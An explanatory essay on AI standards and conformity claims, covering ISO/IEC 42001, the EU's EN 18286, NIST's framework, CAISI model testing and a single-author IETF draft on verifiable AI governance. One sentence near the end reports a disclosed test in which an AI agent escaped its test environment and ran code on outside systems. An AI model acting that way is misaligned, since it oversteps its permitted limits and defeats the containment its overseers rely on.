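# Self-Declared AI Safety Standards and How Unofficial Frameworks Acquire Authority

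## What an AI standard is and what it means to claim conformity

An AI standard is a document that sets requirements or guidance for building, testing or running artificial intelligence (AI) systems, written for repeated use. Some come from formal standards bodies, organisations that states or laws recognise and that issue standards through open, rule-bound procedures. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write their AI standards jointly. Others are private standards, which a company, an association or a single person writes and controls. The law does not protect the word "standard", so all of these authors may use it.

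Suppliers also claim that a product, or their whole organisation, conforms to a standard, and customers, insurers and regulators have to decide how far to believe them. Older industries such as electrical goods, toys and food have settled terms for these claims and institutions that check them. AI companies have borrowed both, sometimes loosely.

### Standards and their neighbours

Official definitions of a standard differ on whether a recognised body must approve it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the ISO/IEC definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It also gives the definition in a 1995 US statute, which covers rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics for products, processes and management practices, in common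 and repeated use. A start-up's safety checklist that no recognised body has approved fails the ISO/IEC definition but could meet the US one once enough people used it. AI companies mostly use the word in this broader sense.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, meets both definitions. A framework is usually looser. It organises a subject and suggests steps, often without a pass mark. One example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, describes as voluntary and without an official certification. A code of practice spells out ways to meet a duty that a law states in general terms, as the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 does for developers of large models. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct. In the AI Elections Accord of 2024, for example,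 technology companies promised to counter deceptive election content. A law, such as the EU's AI Act, binds companies whether they agreed to it or not.

People sometimes treat common industry practices as standards too. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, calls these de facto standards and gives the example of model cards, short documents in which developers describe their models. Developers choose what to include in them. Meta disclosed the training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but not in the one for Llama 2. When every company follows a practice in its own way, outsiders have no fixed requirement to check any of them against.

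### Who does the checking

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) sets out the vocabulary for checking conformity. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object, which can be a product, process, person or organisation, fulfils specified requirements. It classifies assessments by who performs them.

A first-party assessment is an organisation's assessment of itself or of something it provides. ISO also counts assessments by designers, owners, advertisers and investors as first-party, along with those by outside consultants who act on the supplier's behalf and under its control. An internal audit that an AI company hires a consultancy to run is therefore still a first-party assessment.

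Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object being assessed, typically a buyer or prospective customer, though ISO also counts consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not cover payment, and suppliers commonly pay their own certifiers. ISO treats impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate matter, so an assessor can meet the definition of independence and still have an interest in keeping the supplier as a client.

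Whoever does the assessment may then issue a statement that the object meets the requirements, which ISO calls an attestation. An attestation by the supplier is called a declaration, or more commonly a self-attestation, and one by a third party is called a certification. ISO has no special term for one by a buyer. ISO warns that none of these attestations by itself provides a contractual or legal guarantee.

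Self-attestation is a respectable method in the right conditions, and one standard, ISO/IEC 17050-2, covers the documents that should support a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps write that suppliers generally use it where a failure would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist for selling products that fail, or where someone can take those products off the market. Low-risk AI tools may fit these conditions well enough, but the most capable models fit them badly because the possible harm is large and a developer that has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for download cannot recall the copies.

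### The chain of trust

A certified claim depends on a requirement, evidence, an assessor, a certificate, an accreditation body and, sometimes, a public authority. Each has a different function, so a missing one weakens the claim in its own way.

A requirement is a stated need or expectation. Carnahan and Phelps ask that it also be precise, objectively verifiable and complete for its purpose. In their example, a buyer cannot tell whether a coffee pot is electrically safe from a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. The claim "we develop AI responsibly" contains no definite requirement, so any company can make it and no observation could show it to be false.

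The evidence for an attestation comes from testing, inspection or audit. Without it, the attestation is only an assertion, however official its form. A test measures a characteristic by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might give a model a fixed list of dangerous requests and count the refusals. An inspection is an examination that relies more on professional judgement. An audit compares records and other information with the requirements, so an auditor might read the minutes of the meeting that approved a model's release.

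Someone then has to review the evidence and decide whether it shows conformity. In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that sold automated compliance, had produced fake evidence and written auditors' conclusions for firms that merely signed them. Delve's customers wanted ISO 27001 certificates, which concern information security, and SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a company's security controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that these documents can decide whether a supplier wins a contract with a large enterprise or a government. If the allegations are accurate, customers held reports that looked genuine, because a report can look the same whether or not an assessor reviewed the evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on the flawed certificates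 may be liable.

A certificate records the assessor's decision so that people who weren't involved in the assessment can use it. Certification bodies publish lists of the organisations they have certified and the scope of each certificate. Without such a record, a buyer has only the supplier's account of what the assessor found. Certificates also become outdated, and Carnahan and Phelps describe surveillance, the repetition of checks at intervals to keep an attestation valid. Surveillance matters more for AI than for simple household products because a developer may change a model many times between two audits.

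Anyone can set up as a certifier, which is why accreditation exists. An accreditation body examines certifiers and formally recognises those that are competent and impartial. ISO points out that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable, but buyers then have to judge the certifier themselves. In AI, *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) recommended that the White House budget office order a study to guide the choice of accreditation bodies for AI certifiers. In April 2024, Gupta described organisations that awarded certification marks under their own schemes, and suggested a government-run accreditation scheme for AI auditors. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, but according to CEPA the UK Accreditation Service did not accredit the first certifier under its scheme for that standard, the British Standards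 Institution (BSI), until January 2026.

Carnahan and Phelps report that accreditation bodies attest to their own conformity with the relevant standard, ISO/IEC 17011, so the private chain ends in a self-attestation. That attestation is still tested, though by fellow accreditors, through peer evaluations. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* presents these evaluations as the basis of confidence in the system. The IAF, or International Accreditation Forum, closed on 1 January 2026 and handed its role to the new organisation named in that title.

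A public authority can support this chain of assessment with powers that private bodies lack. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises and audits private laboratories that assess products for workplaces. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires third-party testing of children's products and combines it with civil and criminal penalties, import surveillance and recalls. The chain can work without a public authority, because an accreditation body may draw its standing from contracts or market acceptance, but the response to false claims is then weaker. ISO tells people who spot a false claim to complain to the certifier, and offers to help the parties talk if that fails, but it does not guarantee a resolution. General law on fraud or misleading advertising may still apply if somebody brings a case.

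ISO's role ends with writing the requirements. Its *How to verify an accredited certification* states that ISO neither certifies companies nor accredits certifiers, so a company that describes itself as "certified by ISO" has made a false statement even if it holds a valid certificate.

### Why a management system certificate does not certify a model

CEPA reports that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. These certificates do not mean that an outside body has found the companies' models safe, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a standard for certifying model safety.

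A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard gives the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, while a design standard might prescribe copper of a given gauge and diameter. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. In a pipe factory, it would require managers to set objectives, check their output and act on failures. The factory would choose the burst pressure itself, so it could pass with an undemanding target and excellent records.

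The same holds for AI. A product requirement might set a maximum number of questions, from a fixed list about weapons, that a model may give usable help with, even when testers try to trick it. ISO/IEC 42001 instead requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An auditor can confirm that the company did all this, but the model may still fail the weapons test.

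Food producers have worked with this distinction for years. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, a guide to the food safety management standard, states that certification does not mean that the products are certified, that no product will ever need a recall, or that the certifier has verified full compliance with the law. Certifiers apply the same distinction to their logos. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* permits clients to show the BSI mark on websites, vehicles and business cards, but forbids them to put it on products.

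A certificate's scope further limits what it means. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organisation" that seeks a certificate can be a single department of a larger one. A certificate for a company's cloud division, for example, might not cover the team that trains its models.

There is still a decent case for certifying processes, because a test result describes one version of a model under one set of conditions, while a habit of testing carries over to the next version. IAF and ISO similarly say that a food producer's certified system should give confidence that the producer can supply safe food consistently. A good process is probably weaker evidence of a safe product in AI than in food. Gupta cites the researchers Hadrien Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi, who found that AI standards from bodies such as ISO lack the concrete requirements common in other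 fields. An auditor of AI management therefore has fewer outside benchmarks for judging whether a company's own targets are any good.

### One sentence on a website

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn Systems, sells clinics a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Its website carries the line "compliant with standard X". A clinic that wants to know what the line is worth has to ask:

- Who wrote X? If Tarn's founder did, Tarn could fit the requirements to the product it already had. If a formal standards body did, competitors and critics had some chance to object.
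- Which version? Tarn may have met the 2024 text and never looked at the 2026 one.
- Who checked? "Compliant" is an equally natural word for a self-attestation, a customer's audit and an accredited certificate.
- What was the scope? It could be the chatbot as it runs today, an earlier release, or the office that handles Tarn's paperwork.
- What access did the assessor have? Someone who read Tarn's policies knows less than someone who questioned the chatbot, and less again than someone who also read the logs of what it told patients.
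- What happens if the claim is false? Tarn might lose a certificate, owe the clinic money or pay a fine. It might also just edit the website.

Suppose the founder wrote X last month, two employees filled in the checklist, and nobody outside Tarn can see the answers. The clinic can conclude only that Tarn wants to look careful. Now suppose the website has the same wording, but an accredited certifier tested the current chatbot against published requirements, with access to the logs, and the clinic's contract lets it cancel and recover its fees if the certificate lapses. The clinic then has good reason to rely on the claim within its scope. To check which case it is in, the clinic can start by asking for the certificate and looking it up in IAF CertSearch, a public database. The database holds only accredited certificates, so one may be missing because the certifier is unaccredited rather than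 because Tarn lied.

Even the founder's homemade X could matter if enough clinics wrote it into their contracts. Tarn's rivals would then have to follow a text they never voted on, whether or not anyone checked that they did. Anyone assessing an AI standard therefore needs to find out how the text gained authority over people who had no part in writing it, and whether it is enforced, meaning that someone verifies claims of conformity and can penalize false ones.

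## How ISO, IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST produce AI standards

The formal standards bodies start with some authority, though from different sources, while a founder who writes a standard alone, as Tarn's founder did, starts with none. National delegations vote on ISO and IEC texts. The European Commission requests certain texts from CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, and can give those texts legal effect. NIST is a US government agency whose own staff write its guidance. None of these bodies can by itself oblige an AI company to follow what it publishes.

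### ISO/IEC 42001 and the national vote

ISO and IEC are private organisations with national members. BSI, the certifier introduced in the previous section, is also the United Kingdom's national standards body, and DIN is Germany's. ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI is called JTC 1/SC 42. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief on how government institutes could join this work, national delegations have equal votes, so Egypt's vote counts as much as Germany's. The subcommittee works only on proposals that its members make and approve, which in practice means subjects for which the market has shown a need.

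ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management, went through the usual stages. National members agreed to take up the proposal and nominated experts to a working group, which wrote the drafts. Members commented on the drafts and voted on the later ones. Under ISO/IEC rules, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

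A text that gets through this process has survived objections from competitors and from countries with different laws, unlike a company's in-house policy. But delegations agree more easily on procedures than on numbers. They can all accept that a company should set and record a limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice, even if they would never agree on what the limit should be. The science is also immature. The policy brief cites a NIST plan that listed testing practices and incident response as ready for standards, but listed methods for explaining a model's behaviour as still needing basic research.

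### What a 42001 auditor examines

ISO does not certify organizations itself, and the rules for the bodies that do came late. CEPA dates ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, to 2025. For more than a year before that, certifiers had only the general rules for management systems. National accreditation in Britain came later still, when BSI received it in January 2026. BSI represents Britain in ISO and also earns money by certifying companies against ISO standards, two interests that accreditation is meant to keep separate.

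An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor interviews staff and reads records to see whether the company runs the management system it describes. What the auditor finds depends largely on the company's choices. The standard's annex lists controls, such as procedures for managing data, and the company selects those it considers relevant and justifies omitting the rest. The company also chooses which of its operations the certificate covers. CEPA notes that Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft obtained their certificates for parts of their AI operations.

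In slides for a July webinar, BSI (2026) set out some of what the audit does not cover. The slides compare ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. Article 17 requires design checks and validation of each AI system, whereas 42001 sets requirements for the process. The law also requires monitoring of products after they reach the market, whereas 42001 requires the organisation to evaluate its own performance. BSI's table has only a dash for 42001 on serious incident reporting, communication with authorities and a strategy for regulatory compliance.

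BSI had a commercial reason to stress these gaps, since a company that needs two standards may buy two audits. The European Commission, which had no such reason, came to a similar view. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 and found it unsuitable, because the two define risk differently and their management systems serve different purposes. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's management standards start from the organisation's own objectives, although 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society. For example, a hiring tool that rejects older applicants harms them immediately, but its maker might see little risk to itself before a lawsuit.

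### EN 18286, a standard written to order

European standards can gain a legal effect that ISO standards lack. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity": authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. Standards that the Commission has requested for this purpose are called harmonised standards.

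The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced that request in June 2025 with one that matched the adopted law. The request covers the duties of providers of high-risk AI systems, such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint technical committee they had set up in June 2021.

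JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). This probably slowed the work, but it let the committee write for the European law instead of adapting documents with a different purpose.

The work on quality management produced EN 18286. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* adds that experts from ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed from the beginning. Commission officials attended as observers and explained the law to the experts, but took no part in drafting. Seven were registered with JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises compliance with the AI Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials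 reviewed every draft then in progress. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

By then the committee was running out of time. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted an emergency measure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then a formal vote by the national members. The measure allowed the committee to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and to leave the enquiry comments for the next edition, so a standard could be published with flaws that commenters had correctly identified.

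According to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, the draft of EN 18286 was issued on 30 October 2025. The standard seems to have had its formal approval vote after all, since iTeh's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records one that closed on 11 June 2026. Publication followed in July. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, records the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 14 October.

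The gap between those dates matters because a harmonised standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. On 23 July, BSI announced the British edition in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) and described it as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", but it provided none for another twelve weeks. Buyers are warier of such premature claims from a start-up than from a national standards body like BSI.

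CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a framework for governance, control over a system's life cycle, and documentation. The standard applies to any sector. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how an organisation works, so the only AI Act standard with legal effect sets no threshold for an AI system's behaviour. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, requirements on the design and properties of products are preferable to requirements on a company's competence or resources, but Article 17 requires a management system, which left little room for another approach.

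### Late standards and a later law

By late 2026, one harmonised standard had been published and the other requested standards were still under development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing last updated in October 2026. The table draws on this briefing, a list from Portail Qualité (the Luxembourg government's quality portal), and, for the risk management draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

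| Subject | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry closed on 11 November |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
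| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Data governance, robustness, conformity assessment | Separate projects | In development |

According to DIN's summary, the risk management draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two makers of the same kind of hiring tool could therefore both conform while tolerating very different error rates.

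By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It points developers of these models to the Code of Practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards, and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, so companies faced obligations without the standards meant to tell them how to comply. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made it law in July 2026. The regulation moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

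The regulation's preamble lists late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also lists the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, so JTC 21 was not solely responsible. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or deficient, which offered an alternative to postponement. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to write any, though it might issue guidance. The legislators moved the dates instead, so the pace of work in JTC 21, a private committee, affected when the law would take effect.

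In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo doubts that extra time will help much, arguing that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If Raposo is right, companies will still struggle in December 2027 even with a full set of standards.

### NIST's framework and its testing centre

Congress directed NIST to write its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published drafts, held workshops, collected comments and released the final text in January 2023, without any vote by national bodies or companies. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", for example, a company uses metrics to test its system for the risks it has identified. The framework lets the company choose the metrics and decide which results are acceptable.

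NIST runs no certification scheme for the framework. A company that advertises its AI as "NIST compliant" is therefore usually vouching for its own compliance, and NIST has no certificate to withdraw if the claim is false.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Despite its name, much of its work is testing models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 that let government evaluators examine models before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. Some testing can take place in classified settings. By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than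 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

These evaluators examine the product more directly than a 42001 auditor does. But the agreements provide for sharing information to support voluntary improvements. They do not set a published standard that a model must pass, and there is no certificate for a customer to request. CAISI's priorities also depend on the government in power. It renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce.

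### Who sits on the committee

Supporters of formal standards usually argue that everyone affected can take part and that the rules stop any one interest from taking over. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, disputes that this is true of JTC 21. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was about the European Commission's supervision of them.

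The group had counted 143 members of JTC 21 and classed 55% of them as representatives of companies or consultancies. The Commission replied with results from a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right, because a freelance consultant with AI companies as clients might count as a consultancy interest in the campaigners' tally and as an independent in the questionnaire. Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire results are on a members' platform, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer.

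The Commission also defended industry's large role, arguing that drafting needs people who understand the technology and that AI providers are the main users of the finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules modelled on those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory had also complained that consultants could keep their clients' names secret, and the Commission's objection is a poor reason to allow that, even if it is a good reason not to ban interested parties. On disclosure, the Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

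Public money helps consumer, environmental, labour and small-business groups take part. The EU gives operating grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to the Environmental Coalition on Standards and €366,000 to ETUC, for work on all subjects, not only AI. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million in grants for specific actions. ETUC leads a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission says the environmental coalition mostly observes. It also concedes that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of standardisation skills still hold these organisations back. A large company can spread the salary of a full-time standards expert over many products, which a charity can't do.

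### What outsiders can read

Drafts are confidential for most of their development. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the cooperating bodies. Under its code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who else attended or whom those people represent, unless those people have consented. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to widen participation, refers readers to their national standards body for details of ongoing projects.

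Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the minutes of one working group and the affiliations of the committee's experts. The Commission's digital policy department replied that it did not hold these documents. The European Commission (2025) had told Corporate Europe Observatory that January that CEN-CENELEC uploads the minutes to a platform after each meeting, and some Commission officials can log in to that platform. Officials could apparently read the minutes without the Commission "holding" them under the law on access to documents.

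The campaigners relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor them in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts both rulings but argues that a draft is not yet law and that releasing it would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. On this reading, the public has a right to see a standard only once it is too late to change it. The Commission points out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry and that interested people can take part through their national standards body.

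In a reply annexed to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC stress that they have done more to inform the public about AI than is usual for other subjects. They mention a committee website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. These channels help people follow the work but don't show who argued for a clause or which companies opposed it.

Price is a further barrier, except at NIST, which publishes its framework for free. ISO and IEC get part of their income from royalties and charge for most of their standards, so a patient or journalist who wants to check what a 42001 certificate requires may have to buy the text. DIN charges from €173.40 for the risk management draft, which it had issued for public comment. The *Public.Resource.Org* ruling should now help anyone who wants to read EN 18286, but it doesn't help with ISO/IEC 42001, which the EU has not cited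 under the AI Act.

Opening the process further could also slow it down. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a globally inclusive model, like that of SC 42, high on legitimacy but low on both responsiveness and expertise. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee may start sooner. On that schedule, ISO/IEC 42001 would come up for revision around the end of 2028, many generations of AI models after its publication. CEN-CENELEC's emergency measure involved a similar trade-off, since the committee could gain speed only by postponing its answers to public comments.

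The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did not think the Commission's written reply settled everything, and in a letter of 30 April 2026 asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). On 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to include more of civil society.

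Anjinho nevertheless urged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and attached suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's office publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, which maintains that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for their own internal rules.

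## How anyone can publish an AI standard

Anyone can publish an AI standard by writing a document and posting it online, without the committees, votes and public enquiries that JTC 21 has to go through. *Institutional Control Architecture*, for example, offers a framework, an assessment method and a certification regime for autonomous systems at the kind of web address that the hosting company Netlify provides for free. Large AI developers also post their safety frameworks on their own websites.

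### What private authors borrow

Most of the features that make a formal standard recognisable have a practical purpose. Clause numbers let an auditor record which requirement a company failed. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Buyers can use the version number to check which text the assessor used, and the "normative references" list the other documents a reader needs to apply the standard. A private author can copy all of these features in an afternoon, even if no one else has reviewed the text.

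Many private authors also add a crosswalk, which matches the clauses of one text to those of another. A crosswalk can save a company work by showing how much of a new text it already meets. But ISO and NIST don't have to approve a crosswalk to their documents, or even know that it exists. ECI, a membership organisation, maps the fourteen controls of its *AI Governance Essentials* to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. A control can cover the same subject as a clause but require much less, so a buyer would have to compare their wording.

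ECI also offers a badge. An executive signs the organisation's answers, ECI reviews them, and the organisation receives a report and a "verifiable badge" to show customers. ECI calls the standard independent and invites buyers to require it of suppliers and insurance applicants. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, has won customers this way. A buyer who verifies the badge can confirm that ECI issued it. Its value beyond that depends on how thorough ECI's reviewers are, and they apply controls that ECI wrote.

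Another way to make a private text look official is to deposit it on the website of a respected institution.

### One author's standard on the IETF website

In May 2026 Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a US company, submitted a text to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *AI Governance Verified*, Hillier (2026) argues that existing texts give outsiders nothing they can verify. Hillier writes that ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management system but yields no "verifiable artefact", that NIST issues no certification for its framework, and that the AI Act leaves checking to national authorities and to companies themselves.

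Hillier is right about NIST. Accredited certifiers issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that buyers can look up, so Hillier's criticism of that standard holds only in the narrow sense that a certificate doesn't let buyers recheck the evidence behind it. Hillier's account of the AI Act omits notified bodies, the outside assessors that the Act requires for some high-risk systems. It also omits EN 18286, which came out the month before Hillier's latest version.

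Hillier then describes the gap as the lack of any published standard that produces a cryptographically anchored, reproducible, monthly record of how an organisation governs AI agents. That may well be true, but almost any product fills a gap if its maker describes the gap by listing the product's features. None of the draft's own clauses requires a monthly record.

The record that Hillier proposes is called a Verification Reconciliation Object, or VRO. To get one, a company makes claims about eight areas:

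- its inventory of AI systems
- risk classification
- the origin of models and data
- control over which applications staff may use
- prompts and outputs
- access rights
- logging
- incident response

An outside organisation, the "issuing partner", compares these claims with evidence from the company's own systems. For the inventory, it would check the company's list of AI systems against login and network data. A hospital that lists two approved chatbots might discover that its doctors use five. This check is sensible and is harder to pass with paperwork alone than an interview about policy would be.

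Each area receives one of three grades. "Documented" means policies exist, with evidence covering at least three months. "Operational" means staff carry the policies out, with at least six months of evidence. "Adversarial-ready" requires twelve months and evidence that the controls withstand attacks and failures. The overall grade is the lowest of the eight "unless otherwise asserted", an exception Hillier does not explain.

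The cryptographic part of a VRO uses a hash, a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. The original hash goes on a public ledger that nobody can rewrite. Anyone who holds the VRO can later confirm that the record is the original by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the one on the ledger. A match doesn't show that the evidence was true. If a company submitted invented logs, like those Delve allegedly produced for its customers, the ledger would preserve the false record as it would a true one. The issuing partner may revoke a VRO over falsified evidence, but only after someone detects the falsification.

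A competitor could not build the whole scheme from the published text. Hillier promises that the same claims and evidence will always produce the same VRO, but leaves the scoring method out of the document. Two firms that followed every clause could grade the same hospital differently, and the text would not show which was right. The draft lets a "protocol operator" designate issuing partners and makes a public registry the authoritative record of VROs, but it does not name the operator or say where the registry is.

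The crosswalk also lacks detail. For ISO/IEC 42001, Hillier states that the controls map to the eight areas but doesn't match individual controls to areas. For the AI Act's article on human oversight, Hillier points to the clauses on access rights, incident response and the containment of tests. That article is about whether the people in charge of a high-risk system can understand, override and stop it. A company could control access well and keep a good incident log while its staff approved whatever the system recommended.

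Hillier acknowledges some of these limits. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the draft covers how an organisation governs its AI, not whether the AI is correct or safe. Where the draft conflicts with the ISO, NIST or EU texts, those texts prevail.

Certisyn also has a commercial interest in the scheme. On 1 September, Certisyn (2026) notified the IETF of a provisional US patent application relating to the section that defines the VRO. It had filed the application on 24 April, about three weeks before Hillier submitted the first version of the draft. Certisyn has not yet set licence terms, but the option it chose on the IETF's form implies that it will license the technology on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, possibly charging companies that adopt its standard. IETF rules call for such disclosures, and ISO and IEC accept patented technology on similar conditions, so Certisyn did nothing improper.

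Working alone let Hillier revise the standard quickly, whereas ISO committees usually take years. The second version, published in July, added a requirement in response to a publicly disclosed test in which an AI agent escaped its test environment and ran code on outside systems. Companies seeking the top grade must now check in real time that a system under test stays within its limits.

### What an Internet-Draft is

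Hillier's text is an Internet-Draft, a type of unfinished document that people circulate at the IETF. IETF's *Internet-Drafts* explains that anyone can write one, that the opinions are the author's alone, and that drafts have no formal status. The author doesn't need an account. According to IETF's *Submitting your Internet-Draft*, software checks the file's format and the author receives an email to confirm the submission. A draft normally expires after 185 days, and people who refer to it should call it a "work in progress".

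A draft can gain standing mainly by being adopted by a working group or approved by the IETF for publication in the RFC ("Request for Comments") series, which contains the IETF's finished standards along with other documents. Neither had happened to Hillier's draft by its third version, in August 2026. The IETF's tracking page lists it as an "individual" document with no responsible director. The words "Network Working Group" at the top of the draft are a default heading, and no working group by that name reviewed the text.

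Authors also choose their own "intended status". Hillier chose the more modest "Informational". Four days later, Reilly (2026) chose "Standards Track" for *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, another single-author draft. The label records what the author hopes for, but a reader who doesn't know the IETF could easily mistake it for the IETF's decision. Singh's (2026) *Proof of Sovereign Integrity (PSI)*, written under the name of a company called Apex Intelligence Empire, offers companies a way to prove compliance with the AI Act and NIST's framework. Hillier has also reused the VRO, the issuing partners and the three grades in *Essential Eight Verified*, a draft about the Australian government's list of eight cybersecurity measures.

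This is a legitimate use of the IETF's process. The IETF accepts drafts from anyone so that others can find faults in an idea early, and so that people without a large employer can contribute good ideas. Hillier's draft carries the usual warning about its status and cites Hillier's other drafts as works in progress, as the rules require. Misunderstanding is more likely later, when a buyer or salesperson sees the IETF's address and the word "standard" in the title and assumes that the IETF approved the contents.

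### Eleven search results for one draft

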